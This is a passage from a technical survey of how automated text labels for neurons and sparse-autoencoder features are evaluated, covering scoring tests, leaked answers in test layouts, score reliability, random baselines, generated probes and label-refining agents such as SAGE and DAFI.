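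Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that a random sample can also lack activating passages. They imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but activates on only 0.01% of tokens. If nothing in the sample activates it, the label "Socrates" gets a perfect score because the right answer is always no. Paulo and colleagues avoid this extreme case by using samples in which half the passages activate the feature. If half of those were about Los Angeles, the label would score about 0.75, and a reader would know that something was wrong with it but not what.

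### Answers hidden in the test data

The way researchers prepare the passages can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 runs of fuzzing tests on 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The tests were stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for SAE features. Each activating passage was 17 tokens long and cut around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak fell on the middle token 91.3% of the time. If a feature activated most strongly on "buffer", that word would usually be the ninth token.

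Chen wrote a rule that classifies a passage as activating whenever its middle token is marked. The rule uses neither the label nor the text, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating passages) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring. A rule that only counted the marks reached 0.969, because the non-activating passages had more of them.

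Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code and had to infer which version of the code the site had used. If the marks in non-activating passages were instead placed at random, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, which is less striking but still higher than the language models' average.

Simulation tests often mix a feature's top passages with random ones, so a model can also get credit just for identifying which passages are active. Suppose a test has two passages, "a buffer zone between them" and another five words on which the buffer feature is inactive. A model that predicts 1 for every word of the first and 0 for every word of the second scores 0.47, even though it doesn't distinguish between words within a passage. In OpenAI's published data, each neuron's five strongest passages come first. On 400 of these neurons, a rule that predicted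 activity throughout the first five passages scored 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160.

These results show that a high score is possible without understanding the label, but they don't show that the language models got their scores this way. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages. The middle-token rule gave the wrong answer on only 16 fuzzing passages for each scoring model, and the models rarely followed the rule on those passages.

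To see how much a label helps without these clues, Chen cut new 64-token passages at random positions and used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, to simulate 49 features. Jev's average score was 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features, so the labels carried information. Jev had scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages. The new passages were shorter and had a different mix of examples, which may explain some of the difference.

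The two sets of scores ranked the features fairly similarly (a rank correlation of 0.73), and a test Chen planned in advance did not show that the clues changed the ranking. With only one scorer and 49 features, the test could have missed a moderate effect. For now, there is more reason to distrust the absolute scores than to discard comparisons made on the same data.

### Scores that change with the sample

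Comparisons between individual features have another problem. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the labelling procedure on about 250 features from each of two language models while varying one choice at a time. They measured reliability as

ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features)

where the variance within features comes from scoring the same feature under different conditions. A value near 1 means that a feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that the score depends almost entirely on the conditions.

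When the researchers drew a new random set of activating examples for the smaller model, Pythia-160M, reliability was about −0.02 for simulation, 0.18 for detection and 0.35 for fuzzing. The ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Rewording the labels changed simulation and detection scores much less, with reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.82, but the reliability of fuzzing was only 0.24.

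Reliability can be low even when errors are small, if features differ little in their scores. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.05 across features and 0.10 across repeated scores for one feature, reliability is only 0.2, but an average over hundreds of features can still be precise. Average scores were fairly stable in most conditions. But a researcher who picks the ten best-labelled features from a single draw may be picking features that scored well by chance. The poor result for fuzzing is also a reason for caution about its high agreement with human ratings, which Paulo and colleagues measured on 81 labels.

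Even if scores were stable, the cause of a low score would be unclear. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, note that scores based on labels mix up the quality of the label with how interpretable the feature is. The food feature, for example, scored 0.89 with the label from its top examples. Its score of 0.54 with the vague label would, on its own, have suggested that the feature had no clear meaning.

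### Comparisons with random baselines

A high label score does not by itself show that an SAE has found something the language model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models.

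Features from a random network can score well because the network still passes on information about which token it is reading. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which destroys that information, scores fell close to chance. Features from the random networks also tended to activate on only one token or a few. A feature that activates only on the word "buffer" is easy to label, even in a model that has learned nothing about buffers. A high score therefore shows that a feature is predictable, but not that it reflects anything the model learned.

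*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model, Gemma 2 2B, and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, the features' directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from up to 15 top passages each, then judged 50 activating passages and 50 random ones. The restricted SAE scored 0.88 on average, and the ordinary one scored 0.90.

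However, the restricted SAE was far from random, because it could learn when its features activated, which is all this score measures. Its directions could also turn by up to 37 degrees. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a feature that turned 37 degrees towards a meaningful direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a more demanding comparison, in which they set the weights that determine when features activate to random values and did not train them. Only about 30% of those features scored above 0.7. Paulo and colleagues had likewise found that an untrained SAE scored only 0.55 on fuzzing, against 0.51 for random labels. Some bad SAEs therefore get low scores, but the scores don't establish that the language model uses a feature's direction. Korznikov and colleagues present their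 results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

### Hidden mixtures in the most active features

Yes-or-no scores don't measure how strongly a feature activates, and average scores count every feature equally. Zhang and Wang tried to correct both problems. They show a language model three passages, one each from the low, medium and high parts of a feature's activations, and ask it to rank them by activation using only the label. The score is the share of trials in which the whole order is correct. Random guessing would score one in six.

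The researchers checked the method on 80 artificial features, each with a correct label and a label that swapped the causes of medium and high activations. The ranking test scored the correct label higher for all 80 features. Yes-or-no tests scored it higher for at most 22, because both labels described the feature as active on the same inputs.

They then tested more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs and sorted each SAE's features by their average share of the total activation. The quarter with the largest shares scored 61.8%, and the rest scored 64.1%. Zhang and Wang conclude that the features that contribute most are more likely to mix several meanings, and that ordinary averages hide this.

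The difference is small and varies by SAE type. It was 5.9 points for one type and slightly reversed for two others. A low ranking score can also come from a poor label, or from a feature whose strength depends on something hard to put into words. But the researchers found the same pattern without a language model as the judge, in 210 artificial SAEs whose true concepts they knew. Poor labels are therefore unlikely to explain all of it.

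Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a related problem when they ranked features by how much removing them harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in an SAE retrained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. They trace this to a few extremely large activations, which each SAE reconstructs from a different set of features. An accurate label for one of these features could therefore describe an artifact of a particular SAE's training run.

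### The case for automated labels

The main argument for the procedure is that no other method covers as many features. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features would cost about $200, and that detection scores would cost about $5,900 more. At five minutes per feature, a person would need more than 80,000 hours to do the same work. Van der Ben and colleagues criticise automated labelling but call it the most scalable approach and recommend using it with more caution. Researchers can fix many of the problems by drawing test passages from the whole range of activations, adding near misses, removing clues from the layout and repeating the test with new samples.

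The labels also come from ordinary text, the kind a language model usually processes. This is an advantage over tests that use generated text or interventions, though such tests can expose errors that don't show up in ordinary passages, as *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found for GPT-4's labels. A label that fails only on bizarre sentences may still be good enough for finding every feature that seems to concern buffers, so a researcher can examine those few closely.

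But activating passages make up a larger share of the usual test than of ordinary text. Suppose a feature activates on one passage in 1,000, and a scorer using its label accepts all of those passages and 2% of the others. The detection score is 0.99. In 100,000 ordinary passages, however, the scorer would accept 100 that activate the feature and about 2,000 that do not, so it would be right about fewer than one in 20 of the passages it accepted. A researcher who wants to use the label to predict activations in ordinary text needs to test it on thousands of random passages, because 100 are too few to measure a small rate of false positives.

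## Testing labels with generated inputs and interventions

Because random passages rarely expose a label's mistakes, researchers also write inputs designed to do so.

A label can be wrong in two ways. The neuron can stay inactive on an input that fits the label, or activate on one that doesn't. For a neuron labeled "years between 2000 and 2003", inactivity on "2001" would be the first kind of error and activation on "pizza" would be the second.

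Testing a neuron on sentences that fit its label can show that it fails to activate where the label predicts it will, but can't reveal activations on inputs the label doesn't cover. To find those, a researcher can write inputs that fall just outside the label, such as "1999", or collect real passages that activate the neuron and check whether the label covers them.

Two measures capture the two errors:

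precision = (inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron) / (inputs that fit the label)

recall = (inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron) / (inputs that activate the neuron)

False predictions lower precision, and missed activations lower recall.

### Sentences written to fit a label

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied these measures to GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers randomly selected 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%.

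For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. The researchers checked these sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid. To look for missed activations, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them.

The labels' average precision was 0.64 and their average recall was 0.50. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The labels' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was still 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons.

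These labels had high simulation scores because that test used the five passages that activated a neuron most strongly and only five random ones. So few random passages would seldom show that a label was too broad. Suppose a neuron activates on "2000" but not on "2001", and its label mentions both years. About half of the sentences written to fit the label would contain "2001", and the neuron would not activate on that year, which would show that the label is too broad.

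But sentences written to test a label can also make it look worse than it would in ordinary text, because every listed word counts equally, however rare it is. One neuron with a label about colour words activated in a sentence about violet and pink but not on "magenta". Suppose such a neuron activates on 12 of 20 listed colours, and those 12 make up 95% of the colour words that people write. Its label would then have a precision of 0.60 in the test and 0.95 in ordinary text.

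Some errors also come from vague wording. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels for this model contain the phrase "related to". Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. The researchers excluded ambiguous sentences from their tests, but anyone who uses the label still has to guess. The researchers suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for describing neurons.

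### Replacing a neuron's activation

Even a label with perfect precision and recall would not show that the model uses the neuron for anything. To test whether it does, the same researchers copied a neuron's activation from one input to another. For example, a model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers recorded the neuron's activation on "The year after 2000 is" and inserted it while the model processed the first prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001.

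The researchers tested labels about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which cover about 80,000 neurons. The tasks included converting units, comparing numbers, choosing verb tenses and naming capitals. For each task, they ranked the neurons by how well their labels scored for the concept, replaced the activations of a certain fraction of the neurons, starting from the top, and counted how often the answer changed as expected.

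On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Labels about numbers did better than chance, but far worse than simply choosing the neurons that were most active on the relevant words and least active on others. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that measure accounted for 80% of the effect, so relevant neurons did exist, but the labels were a poor way to find them.

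This is weaker evidence against any individual label, because the researchers found no task in which replacing one neuron was enough to change the answer. Even a perfect label for a single neuron would have failed. Information about a concept seems to be spread over many neurons. A simple classifier trained on 16 neurons with suitable labels had an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for one trained on 16 random neurons.

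### Measuring sensitivity without a label

When researchers test a feature with sentences written from its label, they are testing both the label and the feature. A neuron is part of the model, so they can reasonably attribute a failed test to the label. An SAE feature is only an approximation that a second network has learned, so the feature may also be faulty. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) therefore tests features without using their labels.

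To measure a feature's sensitivity, researchers collected 15 passages that activated it, including the ten that did so most strongly, and showed them to GPT-4.1-mini with the active words marked. The model wrote ten new passages that kept what the examples had in common and varied in the same ways. For a feature that activates on watermelons, it might write about a sorbet recipe or an eating competition. Sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

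The researchers sampled 10,000 of the about one million features in an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B and kept the 2,061 that passed their filters. Most had high sensitivity, but the scores ranged from 0 to 1. The correlation between sensitivity and label scores was only 0.24. The table shows how many of the 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9 had low sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Features | Share of the 1,347 |
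|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 82 | 6.1% |
| 0.2 or less | 23 | 1.7% |
| 0 | 8 | 0.6% |

The eight features at the bottom have excellent labels by the usual test, yet none of the new passages activated them. Tian and colleagues warn that three of these results may be due to the passages rather than the features. A feature can respond only to the words up to the point where it activates, and the new passages for these three began with the words that were supposed to activate them, so the features had no earlier context to respond to. A score based on ten passages is also imprecise, since a feature that responded to a quarter of such passages would still score 0 about 6% of the time.

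For the other features with low scores, the new passages seem to have been good imitations. Human annotators compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with real passages that had activated it. They rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the real ones, compared with 83% of the real activating passages mixed in as a check. They rated only one failed passage "unrelated".

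Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but in their data about 94% of the features with high label scores had a sensitivity above 0.5. Poor sensitivity could be more common among the features they excluded, almost 80% of the sample. Some of these activated fewer than 15 times in two million tokens, and others stopped activating when the researchers shortened the features' example passages. I would expect new passages to fail most often for rare and context-dependent features like these.

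Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. One known cause is absorption, in which a specific feature such as "algebra" activates in place of a more general one such as "math". Training encourages this because it penalizes having many features active at once.

### Features near the cutoff

TopK SAEs, a common type, score every feature on each input, keep the k highest scores and set the rest to zero. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, traced some failures to this design. They trained TopK SAEs of three widths on GPT-2, with three values of k for each, and measured how often a feature active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase.

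For rare features, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at k = 64 and 0.497 at k = 128. Making the SAE four times as wide changed the average by less than two percentage points.

It may seem odd that features become less reliable when more of them can be active. The explanation is that the additional places go to features with scores close to the cutoff and to one another, so a small change in wording can reorder them. One rare feature ranked 128th on the original text when k was 128, and fell to 155th on the paraphrase. Among active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% became inactive on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. (A feature can also stay within the top k and still become inactive, because the SAE sets negative scores to zero.)

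Tian and colleagues had found the opposite, that average sensitivity rose as more features became active and fell as SAEs got wider. Both results could be right, because the studies measured different things. Huang and colleagues saw the decline mainly in rare features of TopK SAEs. Tian and colleagues averaged over all the features that passed their filters, and their largest SAEs used a separate threshold for each feature instead of a shared cutoff. In their 2026 tests, Huang and colleagues also averaged each text's activity into one vector before applying the SAE, whereas SAEs normally process one token at a time. Neither study gives a general rule for choosing k.

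A paraphrase can also remove what a feature responds to, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. If a feature detects the word "buffer" and the paraphrase says "cushion", the feature should become inactive. Some of the lost sensitivity may therefore not be a fault.

Their attempted fix suggests that some of the low sensitivity comes from the SAE. They added a term to the training objective that keeps an active feature's score on the paraphrase above those of its closest competitors. On texts not used to tune the method, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, while reconstruction error barely changed. GPT-2 itself did not change, so the improvement must come from the SAE. The same fix helped slightly on Qwen2.5-1.5B and did not help on Gemma 2 9B.

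### Agents that revise their own labels

The tests above only score a label or feature. Researchers have also built agents that use test results to improve the label. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) introduced MAIA, which gives a vision-language model tools for running experiments on an image network. MAIA proposes a hypothesis, tests it, observes the activations and updates the hypothesis until it can answer the question it was given.

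*AnyBottle* (2026) labels features of vision models using MAIA, an agent that can look at the real images that activate a feature most, generate images from text, edit existing images and measure the feature's activation on any of them. Its instructions recommend testing one to three prompts or edits at a time, and it has to settle on a label after 25 rounds. If the photographs that most activated a feature all showed birds on branches, the agent could generate an empty branch and a bird in flight, or remove the bird from one of the photographs. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA and includes an editing tool for such controlled comparisons.

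Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed *SAGE*, a similar agent based on GPT-5, for SAE features in language models. One example is a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". In one cycle, SAGE starts from the ten passages that activate this feature most and writes four possible explanations. For each explanation, it writes a text that should activate the feature if the explanation is correct, runs the text through the language model and reads the activation.

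If the broad label were right, "won't" and "don't" should both have activated the feature, but neither did. After seeing a result, the agent can accept, reject, or refine the explanation, or keep it and try a different text. In this case, the final label was much narrower and described a feature that activates on the end of "can't".

Another feature's label mentioned thread synchronization in computer code, including locks. SAGE confirmed that the feature activated on locking commands in Python, C++ and Java, then tried the sentence "He turned the lock on the door." The feature did not activate, so the agent could add to the label that it excludes ordinary uses of "lock".

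Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on ten features from each of 12 layers across three models, using GPT-5 to write both sets of labels. They measured how reliably a model could use a label to write new text that activated the feature, which averaged 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia. They also measured how well the label predicted activations on held-out text, which averaged 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia.

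SAGE's advantage was therefore much larger on the measure that resembles its own procedure. A label can also score well on that measure by covering only the feature's most obvious trigger, because text generated from that label will activate the feature every time. The smaller gain on held-out text is probably a better indication of how much more of the feature's behaviour the new labels explain.

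*From Input to Output* addresses this weakness by also scoring near misses. In it, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe DAFI, an agent that writes some prompts that should activate the feature and others that are close in meaning but should not. Its input score is

score = 2AB / (A + B)

where A is the share of the first group that activate the feature and B is the share of the second group that do not. A label that is too narrow can have a high A, but it will tend to have a low B, because some of the near misses will activate the feature.

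When a score is low, DAFI changes only the part that failed. If A is low, it narrows the label to the pattern it observed and writes new prompts. If B is low, it adds explicit exclusions to the label and writes harder near misses. One feature's first label mixed words for adding with words for supplements. After five rounds, the label had an input score of 1.0. It covered "added", "append", "bolt on" and equivalents in other languages, and excluded "extra" and "supplementary".

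On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI's average input score was 91.4% and SAGE's was 78.3%. Most of the gain came from near misses, of which DAFI's labels correctly excluded 91.2% and SAGE's 72.8%. DAFI's first labels, before any refinement, already scored 82.1%, so refinement accounts for about nine of the 13 points.

The remaining gain may also be somewhat inflated, because DAFI keeps its best round and the paper reports that round's scores. Suppose a label's feature would activate on 70% of suitable prompts, and an agent tests the label on ten new prompts in each of three rounds without changing it. The best of the three scores will average about 82%. Scoring the final labels on new prompts would remove this effect.

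DAFI can also search for activating inputs without a dataset. It inserts each of about 256,000 tokens into a short template and records the feature's activation. In Neuronpedia's 45 examples for one feature, the feature activated mostly on "the". The search found 22 other tokens that activated it, including the Italian words "nella" and "nei", which both mean "in the". None of them appeared in the 45 examples.

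### Labels based on what a feature does

A label based on activating inputs describes what turns a feature on, but someone who wants to change a model's behaviour needs to know how the feature affects the output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that activates mostly on text about business and competition. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to produce words about war. Neither description is sufficient alone, but together they suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

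The researchers propose two ways to write a label from the output. The cheaper one calculates

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

where v is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its internal activity into a score for each token. The highest values in w belong to the tokens that the feature should promote, and the lowest to those it should suppress. A language model writes a label from the top and bottom 50. The second method, TokenChange, amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and finds the tokens whose scores change most. It measures the feature's actual effect, including anything that later layers do with it.

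Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the labels in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used a label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote text, and did the same with two random features. GPT-4o mini then chose which of the three sets of text matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

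Labels based on activating inputs did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best overall. For Gemma 2, the combinations improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 points on each test. The input test is lenient because a label can pass even if only one of its five sentences activates the feature. It also cannot distinguish precise labels from broad ones, because the comparison sentences are neutral rather than near misses.

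The researchers also used the output methods to activate features that had seemed dead, meaning that no input in Neuronpedia's dataset had activated them. They took 1,850 such features from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For each one, they had Gemini write 150 sentences based on the output labels, and they made another 1,450 sequences by combining tokens that the output methods had identified.

These prompts activated 62% of the features from SAEs trained on the model's main stream of activity between layers, and 9.1% of those from SAEs trained on the output of its feed-forward layers. Most of the successes came from very unnatural inputs. Of the 576 features that activated, 423 responded to a single token placed after the marker that opens a text, and only 70 to one of Gemini's sentences. This proves that some features with no activating examples can still activate, but it is weak evidence that most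 of these features do anything in ordinary text. With 1,600 attempts per feature, some features might also have activated on randomly chosen words.

DAFI writes a separate label for a feature's output and measures the effect in passages where the feature is already active. To score the label, it adds up the increases in token scores that the label explains, subtracts the decreases that the label wrongly describes as increases, and divides by the total increase. Suppose amplifying a feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "tiny" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 2. The label "affectionate words" explains 5 of the 6 points of increase, so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. The label "words that describe animals" explains all 6 but also covers "fierce", so it scores (6 − 2)/6, or 0.67.

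On this measure, DAFI averaged 66.7% and TokenChange 27.8%. DAFI has an advantage in this comparison because it revises its labels to raise this score. TokenChange labels come from random passages, where amplifying a feature may have different effects. TokenChange also required far less language-model processing, at about 5,000 tokens per feature compared with 758,000 for DAFI.

Liu and colleagues then compared the input and output labels of 215 features for which both labels had passed DAFI's tests. The labels had different meanings for 70.7% of the features. For 63.7% of the features, the meanings were different but related. One such feature activates on "tourism" and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. For another 7%, the researchers could establish no connection, as with a feature that activates on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".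 For the remaining 29.3%, both labels had the same meaning, as with a feature for building materials that promotes "mortar" and "limestone".

The percentage depends on what the researchers count as a change in meaning. They count a feature that activates on legal citations and promotes "amended" and "statutes" as changing meaning, but another reader might call these the same topic. When two of the researchers independently classified 40 features, they agreed on 70%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had used different categories and a different method, and judged 41 of 100 pairs of labels similar. Both studies suggest that a label based only on activating inputs often fails to describe what the feature promotes.

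In a model that predicts the next word, a feature can have different input and output labels and still serve a single function. After "tourism in", for example, the useful prediction is a place, not another word for tourism.

### Images generated from a label

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar test for labels in image networks. It gives a neuron's label to an image generator and compares the neuron's activations on the generated images with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. One score is the AUC, the share of all generated-control image pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more. A perfect score is 1, and a random label should score about 0.5.

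They checked the method on output neurons, which have known meanings. For ResNet18, the correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 and random labels 0.47. They also compared generated images with photographs of the same 50 classes in four networks. The generated images activated the neurons slightly more, but the two sets of activations overlapped heavily. The networks therefore probably don't respond to generated images completely differently from photographs, at least for common objects.

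The AUC mainly detects false predictions, so a good score cannot show that a label is complete. Suppose a neuron responds equally to cats and to the fronts of cars, but its label mentions only cats. If 2% of the control photographs show the front of a car and the rest barely activate the neuron, the label still scores about 0.99.

Kopf and colleagues report that labels for neurons in lower layers are generally less accurate. This could be partly a limit of the test, because a generator that draws submarines well may be worse at drawing isolated textures. Prompt wording also matters. Prompts that asked for close-ups worked well for object classes, and more general ones such as "photo of" were better for scenes.

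A generated image usually differs from a control photograph in many ways, so a high AUC does not show which part of the image activated the neuron. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. With these pairs, researchers can change the picture and measure the effect on a feature, which is the reverse of what Gu and colleagues did with their amplified and suppressed reconstructions.

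The test has two steps. The researchers first use human annotations to find a small set of SAE features that tend to be active when an attribute is present. They then calculate, for each pair of images,

δ = (1 if any of these features is active after the change, otherwise 0) − (1 if any was active before, otherwise 0)

Adding the attribute should give δ = 1, and removing it should give δ = −1. If birds with striped bellies usually sit among reeds, a feature that detects reeds would match the annotation "striped belly" quite well in the first step. In the second step, the belly changes but the reeds stay, so δ would be 0.

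The researchers found that larger SAEs matched the annotations better but often responded less well to the changes. They recommend moderate sizes. The weaker response agrees with Tian and colleagues' finding that sensitivity falls as language-model SAEs grow, although the scoring rule might contribute to it. If an attribute has five matched features and each has an independent 10% chance of being active for some other reason, there is a 41% chance that at least one is active before the attribute appears. In those cases, δ cannot reach 1, even if another feature detects the attribute perfectly.

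### When a probe fails

An input written for a test may fail to activate a feature because the label is wrong or because the model that wrote the input misread the label. Misreading is a particular risk for labels about spelling, because language models process tokens rather than individual letters. In the 2023 tests of GPT-4's labels, most of GPT-3.5's invalid sentences involved spelling, and the researchers used simple programs to catch them. A similar problem could affect the feature that seems to respond to the letters "buff", because a model given the label "buffers and cushions" would not normally write *Buffy* as a test input.

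Using the same kind of generator to write a label and to test it can hide such mistakes. *LINE* (2026), for example, labels neurons through repeated experiments with generated images, and CoSy tests labels with generated images. If both generators make the same mistake in depicting a word, the label could pass the test because of that mistake. Testing the label on real photographs as well would reduce this risk.

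Generated text can also differ from real text in ways that affect the result. In the passages that Tian and colleagues generated, the words meant to activate the feature had five or fewer tokens before them in about 30% of cases, and failures were more common when less text came before these words. Two generated passages for the same feature also shared a sequence of at least two tokens 27.9% of the time, compared with 18.0% for two real ones. Ten generated passages may therefore test fewer different situations than ten real ones.

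When a faithful and natural probe fails to activate a feature, either the label or the feature may be at fault. Comparing probes written from the label with probes written from the activating passages can show which. For the feature that activates on "can't", a writer given the label "negative contractions" might use "can't", "won't", "don't" and "isn't" equally often, and only a quarter of the sentences would activate the feature. A writer who saw the activating passages would notice that they all contained "can't", and nearly all of that writer's sentences would activate the feature. This would show that the label was too broad and the feature was reliable.

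If probes of both kinds fail, the feature may be unreliable, or it may depend on something that neither writer noticed. DAFI found one feature that did not respond to any of about 256,000 tokens when each appeared alone after the opening marker. When the agent put "Despite" before each token, 39 of them activated the feature, including "flawless", "manageable" and "reassurance". Someone who saw only those words might have written passages full of praise and concluded that the feature was insensitive when the passages didn't activate it.
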